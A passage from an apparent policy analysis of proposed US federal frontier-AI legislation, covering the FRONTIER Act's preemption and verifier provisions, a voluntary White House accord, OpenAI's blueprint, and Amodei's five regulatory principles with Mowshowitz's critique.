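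The two versions differ on whether they give legislators an occasion to strengthen them. Under the June draft, the industry would have had to come back to Congress after three years to keep its preemption, and safety advocates could have asked for stronger duties in return. A permanent law gives them no such occasion. The July bill lets a new Commerce official write detailed rules, but the summary mentions only a power to raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, which would exclude more companies. If someone builds a dangerous model with less than 10^26 operations, the official would have to wait for Congress to change the law.

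The July bill rules out less than the June version did, but what it rules out is important. States could still protect minors and regulate the use of AI, but they could not add their own frontier duties. The bill also makes emergency orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophe. This would protect companies from improvised decisions, but it would leave the country with no alternative if a Secretary refused to act.

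Enforcement depends heavily on the verifiers, the private organisations that would assess the largest companies under a government licence. They would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Experts differ so widely on this calculation that the same model could pass with one verifier and fail with another. Each company would also choose its own verifier, so it could look for an optimistic one.

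*The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would let victims of a catastrophe sue a verifier only for death or serious injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct, so carelessness alone would not make a verifier liable to them. The government could still withdraw a verifier's licence, and it would report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry. State attorneys general could also sue companies for breaking the rules, which would help if the federal government did little to enforce them.

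Fathom (2026), a non-profit group that promotes independent verification, praised the bill but asked that officials be able to make a company fix a known weakness before a catastrophe is imminent. The gap is serious because a verifier may recommend repairs, but the Secretary could not stop the model until the danger had become imminent, and a fast-moving failure might leave no time to act.

### Where the bill stands

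Congress has not passed any of this. Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December, according to Saxena. The Democrats then won both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. The new version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. It would also require more accident reports, as well as disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build better AI.

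The federal law would become a minimum that states could exceed. In the example above, the advocate would keep the federal law's 10 and a 30% chance of a state law raising that to 20, for an expected value of 13. The groups that refused in June would have got nearly everything they wanted.

They would also have removed the industry's reason to agree. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the Democrats would have to persuade four Republicans. Trump could still veto the bill, and they would need 67 senators to override him. Leicht had warned that even a sympathetic Democratic majority would probably fail to pass a partisan bill. So far, waiting has led to better drafts but no law.

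Other members of Congress have their own versions. Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* notes that Blackburn's draft would cancel state laws only where they conflict with it. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) mentions a Senate bill on testing models before release and a bipartisan House proposal called the AI Kill Switch Act. An advocate who rejects one deal can therefore support another, but several rival bills can also give members of Congress a reason not to pass any of them.

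### A voluntary accord and a company's blueprint

While Congress debated, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The Associated Press described the accord as an agreement to "self-police". Amodei welcomes it because it recommends steps similar to his own proposal for independent evaluators.

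The accord doesn't cancel any state law or block future ones, so advocates gave up nothing for it. It may do some good, because an auditor who finds a problem can embarrass a company. But no court can enforce the accord, and a company could drop its promises when they become expensive. The accord also gives Trump a signed document to point to when someone asks him for a law.

OpenAI's federal blueprint goes further because the company now wants mandatory national safety rules, as Reuters reported in September 2026. In March 2025, OpenAI had proposed that companies cooperate voluntarily with the federal government in exchange for relief from state laws. Mandatory rules are a much better offer, but their value to a safety advocate still depends on which state laws they would replace. Legislators should ask whether states could still set stricter rules.

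### Amodei's five principles

Amodei published his own outline of a federal law on 30 November. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* set out five elements:

1. Companies assess the risks when they begin to train a new frontier model and when they begin to use it internally, as well as when they release it, and they disclose serious incidents.
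2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and regulators can block training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable.
3. Independent evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, much as bank supervisors do.
4. A company waits 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. An agency can extend the wait, and safety work is exempt.
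5. Regulators can block a model that reaches a given level of ability without safety and security to match. Amodei leaves the levels to an agency such as CAISI.

The second and fifth elements would bring back the kind of limit that California gave up after SB 1047. The fourth is milder than the AI Futures Project's proposal to keep a new model out of AI research for nine months, but it is at least four times as long as the 14-day period Anthropic is trying out on itself. Diario TI notes that Amodei presents his company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

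Amodei wants a federal law to be "primarily" a floor, with states free to go further in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have obeyed every AI regulation. He is asking for much stronger rules than those in the June draft and offering the industry almost no preemption in exchange. This is a modest sacrifice for Anthropic, which supported all three state laws, but its competitors may find the offer less attractive.

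Mowshowitz agrees with him about preemption and liability, but would let Congress override state laws on ordinary questions such as content labels, deepfakes and child safety, while leaving states free to regulate frontier models. The FRONTIER Act does almost the reverse, since it keeps state child protection laws and overrides state rules on frontier models. Mowshowitz's version would protect the state laws most relevant to catastrophe, but the safety movement would lose the support of the unions and child safety groups that helped it win in 2025.

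His main criticism is that the outline is too weak to constrain companies. He doubts that anyone can define a risk report that Meta or xAI could not game if it wanted to, and he thinks Anthropic, OpenAI or Google could game one too. Amodei does not settle who would decide what a report must contain and whether it is good enough. Testing has the same problem, because the major companies already test their models and can easily pass a weak test.

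Mowshowitz writes that AI companies have let evaluators in but have not given them the full access of an employee, partly to protect trade secrets. A law could settle this by listing the records and systems that evaluators may see and penalising companies that refuse. Without such a list, each company decides how much its evaluators can find out.
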